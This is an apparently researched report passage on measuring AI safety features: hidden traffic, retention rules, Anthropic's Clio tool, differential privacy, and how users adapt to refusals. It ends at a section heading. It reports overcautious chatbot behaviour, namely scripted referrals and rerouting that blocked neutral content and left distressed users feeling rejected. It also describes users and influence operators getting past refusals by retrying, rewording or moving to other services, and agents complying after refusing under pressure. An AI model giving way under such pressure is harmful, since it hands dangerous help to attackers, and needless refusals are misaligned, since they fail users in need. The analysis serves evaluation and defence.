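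Setting a separate limit on the rate for each kind of hidden traffic can narrow the range. If business customers make up 30% of all traffic and the company is confident that their rate is at most 5, they add at most 1.5 to the overall rate. If temporary chats make up the other 10% that is hidden and their rate could be as high as 50, they add at most 5. The overall rate then lies between 6 and 12.5, even though the company has allowed for a much higher rate in temporary chats than before.

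Hidden usage matters even more when measuring a feature's effect, because the feature may not exist there. A helpline banner in a company's own app doesn't appear in products that other firms build through the API. Suppose the banner halves the visible failure rate from 10 to 5, while the hidden rate stays at 30. The overall rate falls from 18 to 15, a drop of 17%, compared with 50% for the visible rate.

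Automated systems can provide some information about traffic that employees aren't allowed to read. OpenAI offers eligible API customers zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Its safety systems can still check each request as it passes through. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed an extension called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays in storage that the customer controls or can lock with its own encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

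An evaluator could count those alerts but couldn't read the conversations behind them to check how many were correct. Using the detector's error rates from consumer chats would be risky, since a law firm's messages about a murder trial look very different from a teenager's messages about violence. Customers can choose to share the content when they appeal a decision. Like Anthropic's request for feedback on ended chats, appeals will bring in complaints about wrong flags but almost none about missed cases.

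### How long the evidence lasts

A saved ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until the user or a workspace policy deletes it. OpenAI then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* as it stood in November 2026. It makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. OpenAI can keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety reasons, but doesn't use them to improve its models unless the user saves them.

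The next table shows the consumer terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* as of July 2026.

| Data from Claude | Kept for |
|---|---|
| A chat the user deletes | Up to 30 days |
| De-identified chats from users who allow model training | Up to 5 years |
| The text of a chat flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| The safety classifiers' scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
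| Data submitted with feedback, such as a thumbs-down | 5 years |

Under these terms, the cases a detector caught can be kept longer than the ones it missed. Anthropic can reread a flagged chat more than a year later, but if the classifiers missed an abusive chat and the user deleted it, the text is normally gone within a month. To measure the detector's sensitivity, an evaluator has to look for missed cases before then. For flagged chats, the scores can outlast the text by five years. Once the text is gone, a company can count how often an old detector raised a flag but can't check whether it was right.

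Deletion can also create a false trend. Suppose people delete 20% of the conversations in which they mention suicide but only 2% of their other conversations. A company compares this week's traffic, before anyone has deleted anything, with what remains from six months ago. The older sample has lost more of its crisis conversations, so such conversations will seem about 22% more common now even if nothing has changed. The company can avoid this by always sampling conversations at the same age, for example one day after they take place. It also has to de-identify each sample and store it for later comparison, as far as its terms allow.

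Anthropic changed its retention rules for businesses twice in 2026. From June 9, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of retention for its most capable models on every platform, to detect misuse that shows only across many requests. Some firms in finance, health care and law couldn't accept that, and Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed course in September after talking to more than 100 enterprise customers. Eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention while the company prepared a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. An evaluator who compared business traffic in July with traffic in October could therefore be comparing different sets of customers.

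A court can override a company's terms. From mid-May 2025, an order in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI forced the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero data retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. In an update that October, OpenAI said it was still storing some April to September 2025 user data.

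That period includes the launch of GPT-5, so the archive may well contain deleted conversations, which ordinary logs lack. But evaluators can't use it, since OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open it, and only to meet legal obligations.

### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic studies conversations without reading them mainly by using Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A researcher might want to know, for example, how Claude responds when people mention self-harm.

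The researcher writes a fixed set of questions, called facets, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a random sample. Some are multiple-choice, such as "Did the assistant suggest professional help?", and the software tallies the answers. Others are open-ended, such as "What did the user ask for?", and Claude has instructions to leave private details out of its answers. Ordinary code can answer a few, such as "How many messages are there?"

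The software converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Claude then writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, based on a sample of its answers, and a further check removes descriptions that contain private information. The researcher receives the descriptions and counts, but not the conversations.

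Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy of this process on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of Claude's summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. In an accuracy test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

The published tests measured accuracy only on what a conversation was about. Evaluating a behavioral feature depends on accurate answers about how the model behaved or how the user felt, and Anthropic warns against citing the tests' accuracy figures for those questions.

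Clio can also help find a detector's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This narrows the search for missed cases from all unflagged traffic to a few suspicious clusters. But the comparison assumes the model's scores are correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

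### What the minimum group size hides

If something happens in one of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 will contain 2.5 cases on average, and about 8% of such samples will contain none. Two or three conversations are too few to form their own cluster, so the software may discard them or merge them into a larger cluster with a different description. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviors, however serious.

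If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations, a behavior must occur in at least 0.02% of the conversations in that sample to form its own cluster. The software engineer Simon Willison quotes a video about the tool that describes a stricter goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. That would raise the threshold to 0.4%, assuming one conversation per user.

A crisis feature could fall below either limit. Suppose 0.05% of conversations mention suicide, which is 125 in the sample, and Claude responds badly in 10% of them, or about 12. A feature that halves the rate of bad responses would leave about 6. Both numbers are below 50, so the researcher would see no cluster of bad responses before or after the release.

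One solution is to select the relevant conversations first. Before the 2024 U.S. elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting and ran Clio only on those. A sample of 250,000 conversations flagged by a suicide detector would contain about 77,500 real cases and 7,750 bad responses if 31% of the flags were correct, as in the earlier detector example. Collecting that many flags would take about 170 million conversations, or about two days of traffic at 100 million a day. The sample would still miss any cases that the detector didn't recognize.

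When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its policies, it drops the minimum cluster size, skips the check for private information and can trace results back to accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff see these results. Anthropic could evaluate a rare feature with the same limits on access, but outside researchers would be unable to check the findings.

### Outside researchers and 750,000 conversations

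In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool. They were Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May, all on consumer plans.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it. They withheld misuse clusters that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards, but not those that described only what users had attempted. The table shows how much they redacted or removed.

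| Study | Product | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures exclude the results of one question, which Anthropic removed because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Losing 4% of conversations is harmless for most research, but it would be a serious problem for a study of how often people defeat a safety feature, because the missing clusters are the ones that describe people doing so.

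Anthropic also paid for an attack on the data by privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who were given the clusters, a description of the risks, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which will hide more of the rare behavior. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that recovered private details from invented medical chats in the researchers' own copy of the system, and disputes that the Imperial test rules out such an attack.

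A warning in the appendix applies to almost any evaluation with an AI grader. If a prompt requires Claude to name a problem in each conversation without letting it answer "none", Claude will name one every time, however minor. Such a grader has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Its Youden's J is therefore zero, and no statistical correction can recover the true rate. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option or using a separate classifier to select conversations first.

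Even with a good question, cluster descriptions tend to be exaggerated. Anthropic says that agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy." Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so a company shouldn't judge a feature by whether a cluster shrank after the release. Tallies of fixed answers are safer for this. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, so if a user asks for help with an essay and then mentions wanting to die, the conversation might appear only under essays. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

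Researchers would normally check for such errors by reading some of the conversations. Nobody could do that here, so the groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic because WildChat contains more casual and creative writing, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). A company can sometimes check labels against other records instead. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that automatic logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions its classifier had labeled as writing or changing code. A company could check labels for a crisis feature in a similar way if its app records when it displays a helpline banner.

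The early findings from Stanford and Oxford show that the tool describes common patterns well. In over half of the conversations in the Stanford study, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The Oxford group found that users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. A company can't conclude that the refusals caused the pushback, because users who were already argumentative may also be more likely to draw refusals.

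METR's study is closer to an evaluation of a release. Its sample spanned the launch of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage before and after. Claude estimated how long the task in each coding session would have taken without AI, and METR compared these estimates with how long people actually took. In the preliminary results, newer models save significantly more time than older ones, though Anthropic's summary gives no figures. Claude's estimates also correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

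Even with a correlation, the estimated savings could be far from the true savings. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried the method on 5,305 sessions from seven of its own technical staff. It estimated that AI made them about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks, but its author considers this a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. For example, people may give an agent work they would otherwise have skipped, which saves them no time. The comparison between the two models would still hold if the estimates were equally inflated for both. But people may give a more capable model different tasks, which would then account for part of the apparent improvement.

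### Noise as protection

Minimum group sizes are a practical precaution with no mathematical guarantee behind them. Differential privacy provides one. It limits how much any single person can affect a published result. If D is a dataset and D′ is the same dataset without one person, then for any set of possible results S,

P(result in S, using D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, using D′)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a person can make any published result at most about 10.5% more likely. Whoever reads the result learns very little about whether that person was in the data.

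To publish a count with ε-differential privacy, a company can add random noise from a Laplace distribution. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1.

Suppose the number of users who got a bad response to a crisis message falls from 20 to 10 after a release. Each published count has its own noise, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 20, twice the size of the real fall. The published counts would show a rise about 28% of the time. If the true count fell from 2,000 to 1,000 with the same noise, the published fall would be between 940 and 1,060 about 99% of the time.

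A larger ε means less noise but weaker privacy. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise in each count is only 1.4, but a person's presence can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. Repeated publication also weakens the protection. Someone who appears in ten weekly counts, each with ε = 0.1, is guaranteed only ε = 1 across all ten. Tamkin and colleagues didn't use differential privacy for Clio because it is hard to apply to written descriptions. A company could still use it for simple counts, giving outsiders the noisy numbers and a few authorized evaluators the exact ones.

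### When engineers can't look

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude's responses worse. The first began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The other two faults began on August 25 and 26, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

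Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives privacy as one reason the company was slow to diagnose the faults that users began complaining about in early August. Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month, and it deployed its fix for misdirected requests on September 4. Its internal controls limit when engineers can see conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine the interactions they needed to reproduce the faults.

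Privacy was one obstacle among several, and perhaps not the largest. Anthropic's evaluations hadn't detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and the company had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. In response, it developed more sensitive evaluations, decided to run them continuously on its live systems, and planned tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, none of which requires engineers to read more private conversations.

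Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time partly because of a deliberate change in behavior. On April 16, it added an instruction meant to make Claude less wordy. Combined with other changes to the instructions, it made Claude worse at coding, and the company withdrew it four days later. Earlier changes had already prompted complaints, which Anthropic began investigating in early March. It again had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude reproduced the problems.

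### The case for strict limits

A leaked conversation about suicide could affect a custody dispute or lose someone a job, and one about abuse at home could put the writer in danger if the abuser saw it. Reading such messages can also distress reviewers. The court order against OpenAI is also a practical reason to delete data early, because a company can't be forced to preserve or hand over what it no longer has.

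Monitoring can also discourage people from asking for help. In 2025, ChatGPT users learned that OpenAI was keeping chats they had deleted. One post complaining that a judge might investigate them drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Altman called for conversations with AI to have legal protection like those with a doctor or lawyer. The users' reaction shows that people care about what companies keep, but it doesn't show how many stopped confiding in the chatbot.

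The harm from even modest deterrence could outweigh the value of what a company learns. In the earlier example, a crisis feature that 150,000 people trigger each week spares about 7,500 of them a bad response. If closer monitoring led a tenth of them to avoid mentioning suicide, 15,000 people would get no crisis response at all. The company could mistake this for progress, because fewer conversations would mention suicide.

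## How users adapt to a changed model

Users can adapt to a behavioral feature, just as someone might adapt to a product by no longer mentioning suicide because a company might be watching. In the first week after a release, most users don't expect the feature. Later they have some idea of what triggers it, and they may reword a message, resend it, open a new chat, switch to another product or stop raising the subject. An effect measured in the first week includes very little of this adaptation.

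### Counting attempts and counting people

Suppose 1,000 people each make a request that a feature is supposed to block, and it blocks 800 of the requests. Of the 800 people blocked, 400 reword their request and try once more, and 200 of them get through. The feature has blocked 1,000 of 1,400 attempts, or 71%. But 400 of the 1,000 people got what they wanted, so it stopped only 60% of people. A test of first attempts alone would have given 80%.

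If the purpose is to keep dangerous instructions away from people, the share of people stopped, 60%, matters most. The share of attempts stopped can rise without the feature stopping any more people. If each of the 200 people who failed twice had tried ten more times and failed every time, the feature would have stopped 88% of attempts but still only 60% of people.

The count of recorded triggers can be even more misleading. Suppose the same 1,000 people come back the next month, and wording that got past the detector once gets past it again. The table compares the first month with two possible second months.

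| | Attempts | Recorded triggers | People who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Second month, if people reuse what worked for them | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| Second month, if half of the others also learn what works | 1,100 | 400 | 700 |

In the last row, 300 more people are getting past the feature, even though recorded triggers have fallen by 60%. A manager who saw only the fall in triggers would probably conclude that the feature was discouraging misuse.

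### How often people try again

Chat logs show that many people retry after a refusal. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) linked similar story requests across conversations in WildChat, a public chat dataset. After a model refused a sensitive request, 17% of the prompts that followed repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after a response that wasn't a refusal. For the average user, these repeats got past the refusal about 36% of the time.

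Scoring conversations one at a time misses most of this adaptation. When a prompt revised an earlier one, the earlier one was in a different conversation 94% of the time. Among users who tried both, repeats succeeded 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the same one. A company that graded each chat separately would count a refusal and a later successful retry as one good refusal and one unrelated failure.

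The 17% covers only repeats of the same words, so it leaves out people who reworded their request. It also comes from people writing stories with older models, on a free service that may have attracted users who wanted to hide disallowed requests. Some adaptation also happens before the first refusal in the logs. Of the groups of linked prompts that contained an attempt to get around safeguards, 83% had one in the opening prompt. Those users may have learned from earlier refusals elsewhere.

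Newer models differ widely in how often they keep refusing under pressure. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested AI agents that use tools and measured how often an agent that had refused a dangerous request carried it out under continued pressure. This happened after 8% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals, 47% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 60% of Mistral Large 3's. GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of the adversarial tests but complied after more than a quarter of those refusals, so it kept refusing in fewer than 43% of the tests. Such tests can measure how often persistence works, but not how many real users persist.

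### People who aren't trying to beat the system

Someone in distress who finds a response unhelpful or hurtful may reword, retry or leave, just as an attacker would. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most had found that safety measures, such as scripted warnings and referrals to professionals, disrupted the support they were getting. Some felt rejected when they most needed help. After a chatbot flagged one man's message, he began avoiding whatever he thought had triggered the flag. A woman who had already called a crisis line without getting help argued with a chatbot that kept telling her to see a professional.

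Nineteen interviews can't establish how common these reactions are, and most of the interviewees were enthusiastic about chatbots. But other work describes similar reactions. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop interacting. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a review, notes that chatbots have sometimes ended high-risk conversations abruptly, leaving users feeling abandoned.

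An evaluator therefore has to interpret the same behavior differently for different people. If someone rewords a request for weapon instructions and gets them, the feature has failed. If a suicidal person rewords a message to avoid a scripted referral, and the conversation that follows leads them to call for help, the workaround may have helped. If that person instead never mentions suicide again, the feature may have done serious harm. What people go on to ask for distinguishes these cases better than whether they retried.

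A company can test part of this before release. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) scripts a suicidal user who turns down referrals, up to ten times, until the chatbot stops offering them. The user then asks to talk about something else and sends ten messages about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replies. A company could use this design to check whether a chatbot drops the subject of suicide too soon or never drops it. But the scripted user always stays to the end, whereas a real user might close the app after the second referral.

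### The rerouting of September 2025

ChatGPT users noticed one safety feature within weeks. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. ChatGPT would do this regardless of which model the user had chosen.

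On September 27, users revealed that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of conversations. The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au, 2025) traced prompts meant for GPT-5 to a safety model that OpenAI hadn't documented. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing the system on sensitive and emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that it switched models for single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that "sensitive or emotional topics" covered much more than acute distress.

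Many paying subscribers were furious that ChatGPT was moving them off the model they had picked, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. The Decoder later described complaints from neurodivergent users and people under stress, whom a crisis feature might be meant to help. They reported more blocked content and overly cautious replies to neutral statements.

Users' protests calling on OpenAI to keep GPT-4o are much better documented than any change in what people wrote to ChatGPT. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, dated August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 7.9% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions, and 2.3% were mainly about alternatives such as switching to another service.

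Wu cites the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice (complaint) and exit (departure). A hashtag campaign to save a model is an example of voice. People who have quietly moved to another chatbot have little reason to post, so the sample doesn't show that few people left. The 6,270 accounts in the sample also wrote almost ten posts each, so a committed minority could account for much of the total.

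Early reactions can also make a change look worse than it turns out to be, so a first-week measurement can err in either direction. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, 27.2% of posts on that Reddit forum complained about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. Some of those users presumably got used to GPT-5.

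In October 2025, OpenAI reported a 65% fall in undesired responses to suicidal users for a period soon after the rerouting began. If some users who disliked the rerouting had left or stopped writing about their feelings, the remaining conversations would not have been comparable with the earlier ones. The report gave no count of such users.

### Moving elsewhere

Social media bans provide better evidence of displacement, because researchers can sometimes follow users to their new site. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that set up their own websites after Reddit banned them. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on the new sites, but users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization than before.

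Several studies looked at Voat, a smaller site similar to Reddit. When Reddit banned a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory on September 12, 2018, Voat had its most new registrations in one day since 2015, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025). But across six popular subjects, such as gaming and technology, Reddit's forums had 158 times as much activity as Voat's. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) found that bans reduced the activity and size of the communities it studied, but that the conspiracy community partly rebuilt itself on Voat, with users talking to the same people as before.

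People can also move within a platform. *The Great Ban* (2024) cites earlier research in which a considerable share of users from banned forums moved to other parts of Reddit and doubled their posting there. Researchers also have to distinguish moving from talking about it. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) doesn't count a mention of another site as evidence that anyone moved there.

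The bans seem to have reduced total harmful activity while leaving a smaller and sometimes more extreme group elsewhere. A chatbot company shouldn't assume the same result, because a banned community loses its audience when it moves, whereas someone who wants a chatbot to write propaganda can just use another one.

AI companies' threat reports describe such moves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers the return of "Stop News", a Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. This time the operators generated far fewer images with ChatGPT and wrote video prompts apparently intended for other companies' models. OpenAI also linked an operation that Anthropic had disrupted to an actor that OpenAI had banned in 2024. A third network kept posting on X after losing its ChatGPT accounts. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, or removed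 them by hand, after people online began treating them as a sign of AI writing.

In another case, in October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused, as its designers intended. Around two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. It seems to have achieved little, since none of the videos on a YouTube channel linked to it had more than four views. We can't tell whether it would have done better with ChatGPT's help, and a log of refusals would record a success either way.

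Even counting the people involved is difficult. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who planned backup accounts for use on social media. It also describes a separate group whose posts overlapped with those of a network OpenAI had exposed earlier, but not enough to prove a connection. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic traced one effort to copy Claude's abilities to more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, which at their peak sent nearly 3 million requests a day. An analysis that treated each account as a person would have counted one organization thousands of times.

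These reports cover only cases that a company detected and chose to publish. They show that some banned actors return or move elsewhere, but a company can't use them to estimate what share do.

### Four theories of adaptation

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. With a flag count, users may try to avoid being flagged, and engineers whose success depends on the count may find ways to lower it that help nobody.

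In what became known as the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that analysts can't safely use people's past behavior to predict what they will do under a new policy, because that behavior depended partly on the old one. In the classic example, higher inflation had often come with lower unemployment, but if a government deliberately raised inflation, workers and firms would expect it and adjust wages and prices, so unemployment might not fall. Similarly, logs from before a parental alert was introduced record what teenagers wrote when no alert could reach their parents. A shadow run on that traffic would probably overestimate how many alerts the live feature would send. Replay is also inaccurate partly because users change their prompts when the model changes.

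Strategic classification treats adaptation as a game. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, call the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. Contestant starts with an input x and may change it to Δ(x), at a cost c. If h(x) is the correct decision about the original input, then

Jury's payoff = probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

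Contestant's payoff = average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, so Contestant will make the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury should anticipate such changes. Suppose a detector should block messages that score 0.8 or more, and people can easily lower their score by up to 0.1. A detector that blocks from 0.7 upward will stop the right messages if everyone adapts. But a novelist whose harmless message scores 0.75 now has to reword it, and one who doesn't know the rules will get a refusal.

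What users give up by making a change also suggests what a detector should look for. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer whose message links to malware. Removing the link defeats the message's purpose, whereas rephrasing the message sacrifices almost nothing. In their experiments on spam from a Brazilian social network, a classifier designed to account for what spammers give up by changing their messages beat a standard one, even when spammers adapted only a little. Under some assumptions about what users give up, though, finding a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable.

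How fast each side adapts also matters. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that if the company updates its classifier much faster than users change their behavior, the roles reverse, and users in effect move first while the company responds. A detector retrained daily may therefore settle at a different point from one left unchanged for months.

Performative prediction is more general, because people don't have to be trying to fool anyone. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model with settings θ is in use. The loss ℓ measures the model's errors on a case Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

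θ* = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ*)

This means that no other model would do better on the data that θ* produces, so retraining on those data would not change the model. A performatively optimal model instead minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ) with Z drawn from D(θ), so each candidate is evaluated on the data it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. In one version, the true probability is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at the stable value, 0.25. The optimal value, about 0.33, is less accurate about the coin's actual bias but makes the coin more predictable, and the average squared error falls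 from 0.188 to 0.183. The gap is small here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

A company that evaluates a feature repeatedly can mistake stability for success. If a crisis detector's response were so unpleasant that all users stopped mentioning suicide to the chatbot, the detector would make no errors on the remaining traffic, and no replacement could do better. It would get a perfect score in every monthly evaluation. To discover the problem, the company would need to compare these users with users who have a different version, such as a holdout group, using an outcome that doesn't depend on the detector.

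Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss has a suitable shape and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. A workaround that spreads online breaks the second condition, because a slight change to a detector can suddenly alter what thousands of people write. The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when a company uses it, which is unrealistic while people are still learning how a feature works.

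### Measuring after people have adapted

Users adapt to a feature at different times, so a company should plot the feature's effect by the time since each user first triggered it, as well as by date. Suppose a feature halves some bad outcome in a user's first month but reduces it by only 20% after that. If half of the users who trigger it in any month are new, the overall reduction will stay at about 35% each month, and a plot by date won't show that the feature does much less for users after their first month.

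In a randomized test, time is measured from when the detector first fires, whether or not the feature acts, so that both groups have a starting point. People who stop using the product should stay in the analysis with their outcome marked as unknown. If the company excluded them, a feature that drove away its unhappiest users would seem to improve with time.

To count people instead of attempts, the company has to link conversations from the same account. It could give each account a random code that expires after a month, have software count retries, and let analysts see only the totals. This would detect someone who retries in a new chat, but not someone who switches accounts or products.

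Test sets also go out of date. If the same detector catches 90% of the crisis messages in last year's set but only 60% of those in a set collected this month, people are writing differently, perhaps because of the detector. The company needs the old set to compare versions of the detector and the new set to know how well the current version works. It shouldn't build the new set only from flagged conversations, because that would leave out whatever wording the detector misses.

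The most direct check for evasion is to audit a random sample of unflagged traffic. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the detector catches 450 of 500 true cases and raises 1,000 false flags. Suppose rewording lowers its sensitivity from 90% to 50%. Total flags fall from 1,450 to 1,250, a 14% drop that looks like progress, while missed cases rise from 50 to 250. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would have to check about 59,000 unflagged conversations before the change and the same number after it.

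That is too much for people to read, but a slower, more accurate model could handle it, with people checking what it finds. This model may miss the same cases as the detector, so people should also read some conversations that neither has flagged.

A company can find evasion with far less reading by looking at what people do after the feature stops them. In the example with 1,000 people, suppose each of the 800 who were stopped has one more conversation that day, and any retry happens there. A quarter of those conversations contain a successful retry, so reading 100 of them would turn up about 25. This method intrudes more on privacy because it singles out people the detector flagged, some of them wrongly. It also misses anyone who got through on the first attempt, so the company still needs the random audit.

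### Secrecy and the right to know

If users adapt to what they know, a company might prefer to tell them nothing, and secrecy does slow people down. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a cycle in which attackers use a tool until defenders learn to recognize it, and then have to build another. Each round takes the attackers time and money, although Anthropic warns that AI is making it quick and cheap to evade fixed detection rules.

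But Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. ChatGPT's users did something similar when they traced the rerouting. Secrecy also affects ordinary users more than determined attackers, who can run hundreds of tests. A person in distress who gets a strange reply can only guess at the reason and, like the man in the interviews, may start avoiding subjects that were never a problem.

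Users also say they have a right to know. Wu found that 29% of the #keep4o posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o appealed to users' legitimate interests, such as information, choice and fair treatment. These posters don't represent all users, but whether their claim is valid doesn't depend on how many people make it. Someone who confides in a chatbot has a strong interest in knowing whether the conversation might go to a different model or to a parent.

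A company can respect that claim without explaining how to evade a feature. It can announce that the feature exists, describe the situations it covers, and tell users when it has been triggered, while withholding the exact threshold and the examples that defined it. There is a good case for withholding those details if the feature stops dangerous requests, but a much weaker one if it shows a helpline banner, because users who learn to avoid the banner lose little else.

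OpenAI announced its rerouting in advance, but later applied it more broadly than it had described and told users about a switch only if they asked. It therefore got little benefit from either openness or secrecy. Clear notice would still have led some users to change what they wrote, but OpenAI would have known when they learned about the rerouting, which would have made the change easier to measure.

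Delaying publication can reconcile some of these interests. Once a company has replaced a detector, it can publish the old threshold, error rates and audit results with much less risk. Outsiders could then check whether a reported fall in triggers came from a change in users' behavior or from a detector that had stopped detecting the same behavior. Attackers may still learn something if the new detector resembles the old one, so the company has to decide how long to wait.

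## Tests and reports from outside the company

People outside a company can't read its logs, but they can pose as users and check whether a feature does what the company promised. They can also collect complaints, sue, or pass laws that force the company to report. ChatGPT for Teens is a useful case because two groups published tests of OpenAI's protections for young users within about three months of its launch, and OpenAI disputed the more detailed one.

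### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

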